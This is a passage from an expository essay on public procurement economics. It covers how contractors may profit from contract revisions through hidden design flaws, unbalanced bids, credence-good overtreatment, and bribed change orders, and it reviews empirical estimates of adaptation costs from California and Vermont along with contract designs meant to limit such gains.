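The most direct evidence that contractors look for flaws to profit from comes from contractors themselves. Schmidt attended a workshop held by Bavaria's construction industry association, where several company representatives told him that design flaws were the only thing that interested them in public projects, because competition left no profit in the well-specified parts. Consultants who design auctions for large European companies told the researchers that the problem was common in other industries too. These were private conversations, so nobody can check them or use them to work out how often the practice occurs. They are still some evidence, because the contractors were describing conduct that reflects badly on them.

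Herweg and Schmidt call the evidence mostly anecdotal and give a legal reason. If a buyer could prove that a contractor deliberately withheld a flaw and foresaw the harm, a court might find that the contractor had violated its duty of care. A contractor that knew about the flaw all along will therefore claim to have only just noticed it, and the buyer usually cannot prove otherwise.

Bids and change orders are weak evidence of what a contractor knew. The firm that underestimates a job the most is also the most likely to win it (the winner's curse), and it may then press for every change it can get to limit its losses. In other cases the plans omit so much work that all the bids are too low. Bidders may also know from experience that plans of this kind tend to fail, without knowing of a particular flaw they could report. If they all expect to find the same amount of additional work, they all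 lower their bids by the same amount based on that forecast.

Finding a design flaw soon after winning a contract is, at best, weak evidence that the contractor already knew about it. Cashman's crews found almost immediately that the scheme for holding up the old highway would not work. But the manager had not measured the highway and had left the survey to the contractor, so an honest contractor would have found the problem just as quickly.

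Unbalanced bids are easier to study than withheld flaws because the bidder's forecast shows in its unit prices, whereas keeping quiet about a flaw leaves no such record.

Buyers have not always looked hard for concealment, either. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General reported in December 2000 that the Big Dig's program for recovering the cost of mistakes had collected $30,000 in six years, out of about $83.5 million in change orders that raised the question of recovery. The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence of how common concealment is.

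Internal documents can prove what someone knew. A Massachusetts state investigation found that in 1994 the Big Dig's managers had forecast a total cost of more than $13.8 billion, within 3 percent of the later estimate of $14.1 billion, while the public heard lower figures. It also found that Bechtel's president had flown to Boston that December to tell the governor. In that case, managers and officials hid a budget. For a bidder who hid a design flaw, the equivalent evidence would be a cost estimate or marked-up drawing that showed the flaw and was dated before the bid.

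## Influencing what the buyer decides to change

A contractor steers a revision when it acts, for its own gain, to change what the buyer decides to ask for. A practical test is whether the contractor would have acted the same way if it earned the same whatever the buyer chose. If so, it is giving honest advice, even if it profits.

The road contractor that forecasts 30,000 tons of asphalt does not influence the agency's decisions. The bidder that hides a flaw delays the fix and makes it more expensive, but in Herweg and Schmidt's model the buyer still chooses the same fix. Bargaining over price starts once both sides agree on what to change. These acts can overlap with influencing the buyer's decision, since a contractor that conceals a cheaper alternative also changes which revision the buyer picks.

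### Four test cases

Suppose the contractor resurfacing the road finds an old drain and recommends replacing it while the road is open. The drain would have failed within a few years, and the agency would have had to dig up new asphalt to fix it. The contractor earns its usual margin on the replacement, but this is not steering, because it would have given the same advice for no profit. The contractor would be steering if it mentioned only the defects it expected to be paid for fixing, even if each recommendation was sound.

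Now suppose the contractor exaggerates how hard the specified asphalt is to lay in cold weather, and the agency switches to a mix that earns the contractor more. This is steering even if the new mix lasts longer, because a contractor with nothing to gain would have had no reason to exaggerate.

A contractor can also steer the buyer's revisions without saying anything untrue. A software firm might build a payroll system so that adding its own reporting module later costs $50,000 and connecting a rival's costs $200,000. When the buyer wants reports, the firm can describe both options honestly. It has steered the revision if it chose the design to favor its own module, but not if the design was the cheapest way to meet the original specification, and the finished system looks the same in both cases.

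A contractor that bribes the official who approves changes is also steering, although it doesn't have to mislead the official. The buyer is the public body, and the bribed official no longer decides on its behalf. Giving the official better information would not help, because the official may already know that the change is bad.

### When the expert also sells the cure

Exaggeration works because the contractor knows more than the buyer about what the job needs. Economists use the term credence good for a service whose seller also diagnoses how much of it the buyer needs, which the buyer cannot check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use a garage to explain how such a seller can cheat:

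- Overtreatment: the mechanic replaces the engine when an adjustment would have been enough.
- Undertreatment: the mechanic makes an adjustment when the car needs a new engine, and the car still doesn't run.
- Overcharging: the mechanic makes an adjustment and bills for a new engine.

Two protections limit this. Liability rules out undertreatment, because the seller must deliver a repair that solves the problem. Verifiability rules out overcharging, because the buyer can check which repair the seller carried out, for example by asking to keep the replaced parts. The buyer still can't check whether the repair was necessary.

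Neither protection stops overtreatment, and verifiability can encourage it. A mechanic who can bill for an engine without fitting one has no reason to fit it. Once the customer can check, the mechanic has to do the unnecessary work to get paid for it. Similarly, Caltrans engineers who measure quantities on site can catch a contractor billing for gravel it never laid, but they can't tell from the measurements whether the road needed the gravel it did lay.

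The repair a seller prefers to recommend depends on its profit from each one. Suppose a working repair is worth 10 to the buyer, a small repair costs the seller 2 and a large one costs 6. The large repair fixes any problem, while the small one fixes only minor problems. The buyer can verify the work, but the seller is not liable for the result.

| Price of small repair | Price of large repair | Profit on small | Profit on large | What pays the seller best |
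|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | Always the large repair |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | Always the small repair |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 | No preference |

If a small repair is priced at 3 and a large one at 8, a buyer with a minor problem gets the large repair and pays 5 more than necessary. The seller gains 1 of that, and the other 4 covers the cost of the unnecessary work. At prices of 6 and 8, a buyer with a serious problem pays 6 for a small repair and still has the problem. At 6 and 10, the seller earns the same profit on either repair and so has no reason to mislead the buyer.

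Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers should choose prices like those in the bottom row of their own accord, because buyers can infer the seller's incentive from the price list and will pay more for advice they can trust. Their result requires that buyers are alike, that a buyer in effect stays with whoever made the diagnosis, and that either liability or verifiability holds. It also requires the seller to commit to its prices before the diagnosis, whereas the two sides often price a change in scope afterwards. A contractor that expects a better margin on added work than on the original job then has a reason to find more work to add.

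### What sellers did in the laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 students, using the value and costs in the table above. Participants played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a 50 percent chance of a serious problem in each round. The sellers posted a price for each repair, and the buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which repair they needed. The seller then learned the problem and chose which repair to deliver and which to bill for. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

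The researchers switched liability and verifiability on and off. They also varied whether buyers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds and whether buyers could choose among sellers, which made 16 versions.

In theory, nobody should trade when both protections are missing. A selfish seller would always deliver the small repair and bill for the large one, so the buyer could expect a value of only 5. Since staying out was worth 1.6 and prices were whole numbers, the buyer would pay at most 3. The seller's profit would then be 1, less than the 1.6 it would get by staying out. Either protection alone should have restored trade completely.

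The results below come from the versions in which buyers could neither recognize nor choose their sellers. The gains from trade are the players' earnings above their 1.6 points, as a share of the most they could have earned.

| | Neither protection | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Gains from trade achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
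| Undertreatment, when the problem was serious | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
| Overtreatment, when the problem was minor | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, but verifiability hardly worked, most likely because of the prices. With verifiability, about 95 percent of the price lists made the small repair more profitable, and about 4 percent made both repairs equally profitable. The most popular list was 6 and 8, which splits the gains evenly if the seller is honest. Many sellers were not honest, though 27 percent of sellers under neither protection delivered the right repair every time.

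Competition lowered prices by about two points but did not make sellers more honest. With neither protection, undertreatment was 73 percent when buyers could choose among sellers. With verifiability alone, competition raised overtreatment from 5 to 13 percent.

The low rates of overtreatment should not reassure a buyer worried about unnecessary change orders very much, because sellers in the experiment rarely set prices that rewarded it. Studies have found signs of overtreatment where real experts earn more from the larger treatment. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. They also cite research finding that prescriptions responded to doctors' markups in Japan, where many doctors sell the drugs they prescribe. Liability was also unusually strong in the experiment,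 because the software prevented sellers from delivering an inadequate repair. A real buyer may have to prove that the work failed and that the contractor was responsible. Researchers have since run similar markets with language models, which a later section covers.

In the experiment a failed repair ended the round, whereas a real buyer still has the problem and must decide whom to call. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models that decision. A dishonest expert recommends a small repair for a serious problem, and the buyer accepts because it is cheap. When the repair fails, going back to the same expert costs less than finding a new one, so the expert sells the large repair as well. Buyers can even be worse off when more experts are honest, because they then accept recommendations more readily, which the remaining dishonest experts exploit. This result is theoretical, but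 a buyer locked in to one contractor also finds it cheaper to stay than to switch.

### Who proposes the changes

Records of who proposed each change would be a natural place to look for steering in procurement, but studies seldom contain them.

*Impact of Bidding Environment on Change Orders* (Barbarosoglu and Arditi, 2016) seems to come close to showing this influence. Barbarosoglu and Arditi examined 74 public building projects in Chicago and found more "contractor-driven" change orders where the winner had underbid the runner-up by more. For each additional percentage point in that gap, these changes were higher by about 0.23% of the contract value. They suggest that low bidders recover lost profit through the changes they initiate.

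The data do not fully support the label "contractor-driven". Barbarosoglu and Arditi applied it to every change that remained after they removed those directed by the owner or client and those without a category. The remaining changes included design errors, unexpected site conditions and building-code problems, regardless of who raised them. A bidder that misread incomplete plans would produce the same pattern without influencing anyone. The gap explained only about 13 percent of the variation. It also tended to be larger when fewer firms bid, which is hard to reconcile with their view that a large gap is a sign of fierce competition.

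Better records exist for concessions, in which a private operator runs a public service such as a water system for a fixed period and collects payments from its users. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2013) compiles data on more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean between 1985 and 2000. Operators requested 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments requested 26 percent, and the two jointly requested the other 13 percent. Renegotiation reduced the operator's investment obligations in 62 percent of cases and raised the prices users paid in 62 percent.

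Operators made 83 percent of the requests to renegotiate under price caps, where they bear more of the risk of rising costs, and 26 percent where the regulator allowed them a set rate of return. The difference could reflect opportunism or real hardship, since a sharp devaluation can ruin an operator that earns pesos and owes dollars. Guasch suspects opportunism partly because renegotiation came so early, on average 2.2 years into contracts meant to run for 15 to 30 years. Governments can also use a revision to shift profit to their own side, a possibility that *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* examines in 307 water and transport projects.

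For software, the fullest account concerns the payroll system that IBM built for Queensland's health department in Australia. The price rose from A$6.19 million to A$25.7 million over roughly 220 changes. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, writes that IBM proposed some of the changes and the state proposed others, but does not say how many each proposed. He also doubts that it always matters who proposed a change. For example, the two sides had agreed on Change 184 well before the state formally initiated it.

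IBM helped to diagnose what the department needed and then supplied it, as the seller of a credence good does. It had about a month to work out the requirements, and the stated reason for many later changes was "missed" requirements. Chesterman found that IBM knew the scope would have to grow and that going ahead anyway suited its short-term commercial interest. But he also found that IBM had made genuine attempts to learn what the department needed, while the department had been "passive, perhaps lazy" in telling it. A payroll system that omits real requirements does need changing. The findings therefore show that IBM foresaw revisions and stood to gain from them, but not that it steered them.

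The people involved disagreed about what the changes were. According to iTnews' *QLD Health ignored IBM contract breaches*, a lawyer for the state would not sign change requests because he could not tell whether they covered defects or real changes in scope. In testimony quoted in iTnews' *QLD Health payroll will never be automated*, an IBM manager blamed the client: "We were trying to freeze scope, they were trying to keep it open ended".

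Changes to a second Queensland contract, for a system to collect unpaid fines, added A$10.3 million to the original A$13.8 million, and the state ended up with no system. The Queensland Audit Office's *Report 10* attributes the changes to the two sides' different understandings of the requirements.

### Bribed change orders

Bribery cases provide the clearest evidence that contractors influence what buyers change, because investigators could establish what the contractor paid for. Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, bribed about 600 politicians and officials in ten Latin American countries. Campos, Engel and colleagues traced 88 of its projects in eight of those countries in *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure*. Renegotiation raised costs by 70.8 percent on the 62 projects with bribes and by 5.6 percent on the 26 without.

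Those percentages are weighted toward large projects, and Argentina's six projects account for more than half of the total increase. With every project weighted equally, they are 59.1 and 16.3 percent. In Brazil, where Campos and colleagues had data on another 105 projects, the weighted increases were 18.9 percent with bribes and 4.1 percent without. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference the bribes caused, since Odebrecht may have chosen to bribe on projects that were easy to enlarge. Campos and colleagues found evidence that the company had paid for better terms in renegotiation on only 30 of the 62.

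In the Dominican Republic, court records describe $1.6 million in bribes to enlarge an aqueduct, which added $89 million to the contract. Odebrecht also bribed an executive of the state electricity company to add a separate road to a contract for a hydroelectric plant, which added $88 million.

Officials can also sell a bidder the promise of a revision before the contract is awarded. *Case Example of Change Order Abuse*, from the anti-corruption center IACRC, describes a $25 million agricultural laboratory in Central Asia. A representative of the project's management offered a US company the contract for a "consulting" fee of 20 percent, which he would share with project officials. The company asked how it could pay that much and still be the lowest bidder. He said the company could bid very little for the expensive humidity and temperature controls, because change orders would remove them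 after the award.

Suppose honest bidders price the controls at $7 million and everything else at $18 million. The favored company bids $1 million for the controls and $23.5 million for the rest, and wins with a total of $24.5 million. When the official removes the controls, the company loses the $1 million payment for them but keeps $23.5 million for work that honest bidders would have done for $18 million. The extra $5.5 million covers the fee of $4.9 million. This is an unbalanced bid with a guaranteed forecast, because the official who tells the company that the controls will be removed is also the one who removes them.

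The US company agreed, but the representative found a more lucrative deal with another bidder, and the company reported him. The project's main donor investigated and barred both the representative and the other bidder from its contracts. IACRC does not name the parties, so its account helps explain how the scheme works but not how often it happens.

### Getting a second opinion

Outside cases like these, a buyer usually sees only a proposal and some reasons for it. A contractor that recommends gravel under a road may be right about the ground or may want the extra work, and the change order would be the same either way.

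One remedy is to separate diagnosis from supply. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of doctors prescribing drugs that pharmacies sell. Balafoutas (2020) includes second opinions among the remedies researchers have studied. In the road example, the agency could ask an engineer with no stake in the work whether the gravel is needed. If the gravel costs $60,000 and a reliable opinion costs $5,000, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the gravel is unnecessary is more than one in twelve. This calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the torn-up road closed in the meantime, which can easily exceed the engineer's fee.

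The second expert also has to be honest. New York City's second expert on CityTime, a timekeeping and payroll project run by the contractor SAIC that began at about $73 million, was Mark Mazer, the senior quality-assurance consultant. The city's Department of Investigation found that his duties included recommending amendments to SAIC's contract, and that he had led a conspiracy to defraud the city. Prosecutors quoted by City Limits said he helped shape and approve changes that increased staffing while steering the new business to two consulting firms that received over $76 million.

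The contract also changed from a fixed price to level-of-effort pricing, which left the city responsible for most later overruns, as the U.S. Attorney explained in WNYC's *CityTime Payroll Scandal a Cautionary Tale*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Leaders of CityTime Fraud Scheme Each Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court* records 20-year prison terms for Mazer and SAIC's project manager. SAIC forfeited $500.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Science Applications International Corporation Enters Into Agreement With Manhattan U.S. Attorney's Office* (2012).

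Even an honest second expert can miss earlier steering. An expert who compares the two reporting modules for the payroll system will correctly advise the buyer to take the original firm's, because it is $150,000 cheaper. To find out whether the firm had arranged that choice, the expert would have to review the original design and ask what else the firm could have built at the time for the same money.

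## How much contractors gain from changes, and what changes cost

A change order raises what the buyer pays, but only part of the extra payment can be profit. On the Vermont projects with change orders, the average winning bid was below the engineer's estimate and the average final payment was above it. Some of the increase from bid to final payment bought more asphalt or other extra work. Some may have been rent, and some may have covered costs that better plans would have avoided. People who say contractors get rich on changes are assuming that most of the increase was rent.

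### What a change costs beyond the new work

Adaptation cost is what a change costs beyond the direct cost of the changed work. Bajari and colleagues divide it into disruption and renegotiation, and one of them saw both as a college student on a highway crew. The crew was laying hot asphalt over an old concrete road with latex sealer in its cracks, and the heat sometimes made the sealer explode through the new surface. Laborers had to dig the sealer out of thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while trucks often waited an hour to unload. The contractor wanted to use more machines and fewer people, but the state preferred hand work because the machines left some sealer behind. The two sides argued at length over the bill.

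Digging out the sealer was the changed work, the trucks' waiting was disruption, and the argument was renegotiation. Bajari and colleagues write that changes can easily halve the asphalt a crew lays in a day, which may double the cost of labor and equipment. Caltrans recorded what it paid for each change but not what the change cost the contractor, so the researchers infer that cost from bids.

### Inferring the cost from bids

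Suppose several equally efficient contractors compete for the resurfacing job. The road as specified would cost each of them $700,000, including a normal return, and competition leaves them no profit beyond that return. They all expect to find the unstable ground, and they expect Caltrans to pay $60,000 for a change order that costs them $40,000 in digging and gravel.

| | Winning bid | Change order | Buyer pays | Contractor's cost | Rent |
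|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans include the gravel | $740,000 | $0 | $740,000 | $740,000 | $0 |
| All bidders expect the change, which causes no disruption | $680,000 | $60,000 | $740,000 | $740,000 | $0 |
| All bidders expect the change, which adds $30,000 of disruption and haggling | $710,000 | $60,000 | $770,000 | $770,000 | $0 |
| Only the winner expects the change, which causes no disruption | $700,000 | $60,000 | $760,000 | $740,000 | $20,000 |

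Without disruption, the contractor earns $20,000 on the change, so every bidder lowers its bid by $20,000 and the buyer pays no more than it would have with complete plans. With $30,000 of disruption and haggling, the contractor loses $10,000 on the change, so every bidder raises its bid by that amount. Competition removes the rent, as it does with a hidden design flaw, but the buyer still pays for the whole $30,000 of waste. In the bottom row, the rivals do not foresee the change, so the winner can bid just under $700,000 and keep the $20,000 as rent.

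Bajari and colleagues apply this reasoning in reverse. They assume that all bidders have the same correct expectations about changes, and compare bids on contracts that later had larger and smaller change payments. They control for each contractor's size and distance from the site, and for the cost of the listed items, which they calculate from Caltrans' own price estimates and the quantities actually used. If change payments were pure profit, each expected dollar would lower bids by a dollar. In their data, bids rise with most kinds of change payment, so contractors must expect those changes to cost them more than they bring in.

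In the example with disruption, contractors expect a payment of $60,000 and raise their bids by $10,000, so they must expect to spend $70,000, or about $1.17 for each dollar they receive. Of that, $40,000 is for ordinary digging and gravel, and the other $30,000, or 50 cents per dollar received, is adaptation cost. An analyst who cannot see the cost of the digging and gravel will mistake the whole $1.17 for adaptation cost. The 2007 draft of the Caltrans study has this problem because its data do not include the quantities behind extra work. It acknowledges this in a footnote and tries to bound the resulting error.

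### Estimates from California

Adaptation costs, estimated at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid in the published version of the study, are much larger than the markups that Bajari and colleagues estimate. Jung and colleagues report that the estimated markup in California is 3.7 percent if the analysis ignores changes, 8.1 percent if it includes the payments for changes and their direct costs, and 3.8 percent if it also includes adaptation costs. Leaving out adaptation costs would therefore make changes appear to more than double a contractor's margin.

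The cost per dollar of change is less certain. *Adaption Costs in Public Procurement Auctions*, a problem set Collin wrote for a master's thesis, repeats part of the analysis on the published study's data, which cover 1999 to 2005. The table compares Collin's results with those of the 2007 draft, which covered only 1999 and 2000, and with those Collin reports from the published study's fuller model. "Adjustments" are lump sums that correct the payment for a listed item, usually because its quantity was far from the estimate.

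| Adaptation cost per dollar of | 2007 draft | Collin, two methods | Published fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustments in the contractor's favor | $2.57 | $1.80 and $1.90 | $2.10 |
| Adjustments in the buyer's favor | $2.71 | $0.70 and $0.50 | $2.40 |
| Extra work | $1.96 | $1.17 and $1.23 | $1.23 |
| Deductions for late or faulty work | $6.36 | $0.40 and $1.60 | $1.50 |

Collin uses an example to explain why a contractor would spend $1.80 to obtain $1. Caltrans wants to cut a payment by $1. If the contractor accepts, it loses $1. If it spends $1.80 on arguing and wins a $1 adjustment in its favor, it loses only 80 cents. The records then show a $1 gain from the change, although the contractor would have been better off if the question had never come up.

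Estimates of the total adaptation cost agree more closely than estimates for each kind of change. The total is about 10 percent of the winning bid in the draft and 13 percent in Collin's estimate, both within the published range. But the estimated cost per dollar of deductions differs by a factor of four between the draft and the published model. With Collin's second method, the estimates for deductions and for adjustments in the buyer's favor are too imprecise to rule out an adaptation cost of zero.

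Extra work is a larger concern, because the bid regressions may count ordinary construction as adaptation cost. Payments for extra work averaged 6.1 percent of the engineer's estimate in Collin's data. If those payments covered only the direct cost of the work, and the regression accounted for none of that cost, nearly half of Collin's 13 percent would be ordinary construction. The rest would be close to the bottom of the published range. I would therefore put more weight on the lower half of that range, though even 7.5 percent is about twice the estimated markup.

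Difficult sites could also distort the analysis. A mountain road costs more to build and needs more changes, so bids and changes would rise together even if changes cost nothing extra. To address this, Bajari and colleagues compare projects by the engineer in charge, because some Caltrans engineers approve changes more freely than others. They assume that the engineer affects the contractor's costs only through the changes.

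Later evidence casts some doubt on that assumption. Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, find that the choice of engineer explains a meaningful share of what California pays for resurfacing. In their preliminary estimate, replacing a construction engineer at the 95th percentile of cost with a median one would save $220,000 per project. The difference could arise because costlier engineers are more generous with change orders. But an engineer who is slow to inspect work or hard to deal with would also raise a contractor's costs, and the Caltrans study would wrongly attribute those costs to changes.

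### Estimates from Vermont

Because Vermont's records contain more than 50,000 unit prices from 846 bids, researchers can examine more closely where contractors put their profit. Multiplying Jung and colleagues' averages by the number of projects gives about $33 million in payments for new items, $29 million for larger quantities and $9 million for index adjustments. Smaller quantities and dropped items reduced payments by about $26 million.

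Jung and colleagues focus on larger quantities, the changes that reward an unbalanced bid. They selected road projects worth between $200,000 and $5 million that drew two or three bidders. They inferred the contractor's cost for each bid from the bid's price and chance of winning. The table shows the median markup over cost in two comparisons.

| Comparison projects | Projects where quantities grew | Comparison projects | Items that grew | Same items in comparison projects |
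|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantity increases, but possibly other changes | 8.8% | 6.1% | 15.9% | 6.5% |
| No changes at all | 8.8% | 4.6% | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Markups were thus about 3 to 4 percentage points higher on whole projects and 7 to 9 points higher on the items that grew. On a job that costs $2 million, 3 to 4 points is $60,000 to $80,000. In projects where some items grew, contractors also accepted lower markups on the other items, with a median of 2.2 percent compared with 4.7 percent for the same items in projects without changes. This is the pattern we would expect from unbalanced bidding.

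The estimated effect on items was 16 to 18 percent in Jung's *Three Essays on Contract Renegotiation* (2014), 7 to 9 percent in the 2016 working paper, and 10 to 17 percent in the published article by Jung, Lamarche and colleagues (2019). In all three versions, markups were higher on the items that grew.

The project-level gain is less certain. The interval around the 8.8 percent estimate runs from 3.7 to 12.5 percent, which includes both comparison figures. The projects where quantities grew were also larger and more complex, averaging 61 items instead of about 45. Jung and colleagues control for such differences, but they acknowledge that a markup can include a premium for risk. A contractor that charges more because a job is unpredictable isn't necessarily profiting from the revisions. The item-level estimates also rest on few observations. One kind of paving, for example, grew in only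 five of the bids they compared.

### Why the two studies differ

The results probably differ mainly because the studies count different changes. The Vermont markups come from larger quantities, which contractors can price in advance. The Caltrans estimates come from adjustments, extra work and deductions, which the two sides often have to negotiate. Also, rivals that read the same incomplete plans can anticipate extra work equally well.

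Jung's dissertation supports this explanation, because it examines both kinds of change in the same state. Projects with extra work had significantly higher costs than projects without it, but similar markups. Bidders raised their prices to cover the risk and the additional costs. Vermont's contractors therefore appear to have earned more from larger quantities, while extra work raised their costs but not their margins, much as in California.

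Estimates of costs and profits also depend on whether they are measured for single items or whole projects. In Vermont, unit costs were clearly higher for items that grew, and contractors there say that suppliers charge more for rushed deliveries and give smaller discounts on small ones. But the total cost of a project was only about 2 percent higher where quantities had grown, a difference that Jung and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Vermont is therefore weak evidence against adaptation costs. Similarly, a large markup on one item is a poor guide to the profit on the whole job, because the contractor may have given up most of it on other items to win the contract.

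California's contracts also drew more competition, with 4.7 bids on average compared with 3.35 in Vermont. The Vermont markup estimates come only from projects with two or three bidders, and the state's top two firms won a third of all projects there. With fewer rivals, a contractor is more likely to be the only one that foresees a change, as in the bottom row of the worked example.

The studies' assumptions about bidders' foresight explain little of the difference. In the California study, Bajari and colleagues assume that bidders forecast changes correctly, while Jung and colleagues assume that bidders know only how often each item's quantity has increased in the past. The quantity of one kind of paving had increased in 29 percent of the projects that used it, and the quantities of some items had never increased. When Jung and colleagues instead assumed correct forecasts, the median markup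 in their data rose only from 8.8 to 9.5 percent.

A third study shows how much the results depend on the model's assumptions. An and Tang (2015), in *Identification and Estimation of Auctions with Incomplete Contracts*, use the California data but model the bargaining over each change, assuming that Caltrans and the contractor adopt a change only if it is worth more than it costs, and then split the gain. An and Tang find that contractors have significantly more bargaining power than Caltrans, and that bid markups average around 9 percent and rise sharply when there are fewer bidders.

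This seems closer to the view that contractors profit from changes. But the model assumes that bargaining wastes nothing, so An and Tang could not have used it to detect the haggling costs that Bajari and colleagues were looking for. Contractors also don't necessarily keep what they win in bargaining. In the model, they bid lower because they expect this gain, which is why An and Tang find that ignoring changes overstates the markups.

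Large firms might still have an advantage. Jung finds that Vermont's top firms were more likely to renegotiate their contracts and attributes this to better information about which projects would change. But there was very little evidence that top firms' change orders cost the state more than other firms' did. Change orders were also more common when bidders disagreed more about a project's value, or when the winning bidder disagreed more with the state's engineers. Some bidders may have seen problems that others missed, but vague plans would also produce both disagreement and changes.

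### A newer survey of the states

Liscow and colleagues provide the most recent figures. They surveyed transportation officials and contractors across the 50 states about a standard job, resurfacing five miles of two-lane road, and compared the answers with what each state pays for such work. Respondents expected 3.8 change orders on average. States where they expected one additional change order paid about $25,000 more per lane-mile, roughly 7 percent of the average cost. Each additional bidder on a project was associated with costs about $30,000 lower per lane-mile.

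These are correlations, and Liscow and colleagues suggest two explanations. Changes may raise costs directly through delay and renegotiation, or they may be a symptom of an understaffed agency that also overpays for other reasons. Neither explanation requires contractors to profit from the changes, and the survey does not measure their profit. Many contractors blamed poor plans made by outside consultants. Construction Briefing's *Why contractor consolidation and public cutbacks drive up US road build costs* reports that more than three quarters of the respondents, who included 123 officials and 211 contractors, named changes in scope as the main reason for cost overruns.

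### Defense, concessions and software

Revisions are common outside road building too, but most of the evidence concerns how often they happen and what buyers pay. Jung collects several earlier results:

- In French defense procurement, Oudot (2006) found that 56 percent of contracts were renegotiated, which raised their cost by 5 to 30 percent.
- In Latin America, Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008) found renegotiation in 53 percent of transport concessions and 76 percent of water concessions, in a sample of about 307 contracts from five countries.
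- In the United Kingdom, Bourn (2001) reported changes in 55 percent of projects under the Private Finance Initiative, in which private companies finance and run public facilities.

A cost increase of 5 to 30 percent could consist of useful additions, rent, adaptation costs or a mix of them. To separate them, a researcher needs records like California's, which cover bids, quantities and later payments. Software contracts seldom provide such data, because a fixed-price bid for custom software may have no unit prices to compare. The price Queensland paid IBM for its payroll system more than quadrupled, but we can't tell from that how much of the increase was profit.

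US federal contracts offer better evidence on what causes overruns. Liscow and colleagues cite a study by Carril and co-authors (2022) of rules that require the Department of Defense to publicize its contracts. Publicity attracted more bidders and lowered the winning bids, but the contracts then had more delays and cost overruns. Firms may have bid low and recovered the money through changes, or publicity may have brought in less capable firms that bid too low by mistake.

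The buyer's own staff can also cause overruns. Warren (2014) found that when retirements left the remaining federal procurement officers with more work, renegotiation became more likely and contracts cost more. These retirements do not change contractors' desire for profit, so at least part of the increase must come from the buyer's side, perhaps because overworked officers write poorer contracts or have less time to question a contractor's claims.

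## Contract designs that reduce the gain in procurement

A buyer can reduce what contractors gain from revisions by changing the type of contract, negotiating instead of holding an auction, paying bidders who report flaws, or approving fewer changes. None of these blocks all four ways to profit, and some can cost the buyer more than they save.

### Cost-plus contracts

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays for changed work at cost, so the two sides have little to negotiate when the plans prove wrong. The contractor has no unit prices to skew and gains little by hiding a flaw. In the earlier example, a contractor that kept quiet about a flaw collected 75 for a repair that cost 50. Under a cost-plus contract, it would collect only the 50, unless the change also raised its fee.

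The disadvantage, as in Bajari and Tadelis's model, is that the contractor has less reason to keep costs down. Suppose a fixed price makes a job $40,000 cheaper to build, but costs the buyer an extra $100,000 in haggling and delay if the plans fail. The fixed price is then the better choice if the chance of failure is below 40 percent.

Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer also has to check the contractor's bills. Bajari and colleagues cite a 1986 survey of buyers and contractors on 36 building projects. Respondents rated cost-plus contracts as more flexible and less adversarial than fixed-price ones, but more work for the buyer to administer.

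Cost-plus contracts do little to stop a contractor from recommending unnecessary work. A fee fixed in dollars removes some of the profit from that work, but the contractor bears none of its cost and can use it to keep crews busy.

For the most complex products, the buyer may do better to produce in-house than to hire a contractor. Bajari and Tadelis apply the model to this choice in *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (2000), an earlier version of their paper, and conclude that in-house production is better when the product is more complex.

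### Negotiating with one contractor

Buyers usually negotiate cost-plus contracts rather than auctioning them, because an auction can easily pick the wrong firm. Suppose one builder would spend $700,000 on a job and wants a fee of $60,000, while a less efficient builder would spend $800,000 but accept a fee of $40,000 because it has fewer other offers. An auction on the fee would select the second builder, and the buyer would pay $80,000 more in total.

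Private buyers negotiate often. Bajari and colleagues examined non-residential building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000:

| How the buyer chose the contractor | Private projects (4,087) | Public projects (21,511) |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 43% | 1% |
| Bidding by invited firms | 37% | 0.2% |
| Bidding by prequalified firms | 1% | 2% |
| Open bidding | 18% | 97% |

Private buyers were more likely to negotiate when a project was larger or involved more kinds of work, such as wiring and plumbing. In the simplest statistical model, doubling both a project's value and its floor area raises the odds of negotiation by about a quarter. Buyers also negotiated more when construction in their county was booming and fewer contractors were free to bid. The contractors they negotiated with tended to be more experienced.

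This fits the theory that auctions suit simple jobs, but it is indirect evidence. The data do not include the projects' final costs or the type of contract signed. Bajari and colleagues rely on industry sources for the link between negotiation and cost-plus contracts. The results show what buyers spending their own money preferred, and those buyers may also have wanted privacy or less paperwork.

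Negotiation could also help because the contractor talks to the buyer before the design is final. *Auctions versus Negotiations* (Herweg and Schmidt, 2017) shows that a contractor might then volunteer what it knows, because no rivals can use its ideas and revealing an improvement early leaves more to share. If an improvement is worth 80 before the contract and 50 afterwards, and the two sides split the gain equally, the contractor gets 40 by revealing it early and 25 by waiting.

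This result depends on the contractor bargaining equally well before and after signing, but a buyer usually has less choice once work has begun. If the contractor could get 90 percent of the gain then, it would make 45 by waiting and would keep quiet. Bajari and colleagues are therefore less optimistic, and warn that even a negotiated fixed price gives a contractor strong reasons to conceal problems.

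The buyer also gives up competition on the entire project to get this advice. The table below uses a simplified version of Herweg and Schmidt's model, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The original design is worth 1,200 to the buyer and costs either of two sellers 1,000 to build. Both sellers know of the same improvement, and the buyer and seller split any gain from bargaining equally.

| Value of the improvement | Cost if made early | Additional cost if made late | Buyer's gain with an auction | Buyer's gain with negotiation |
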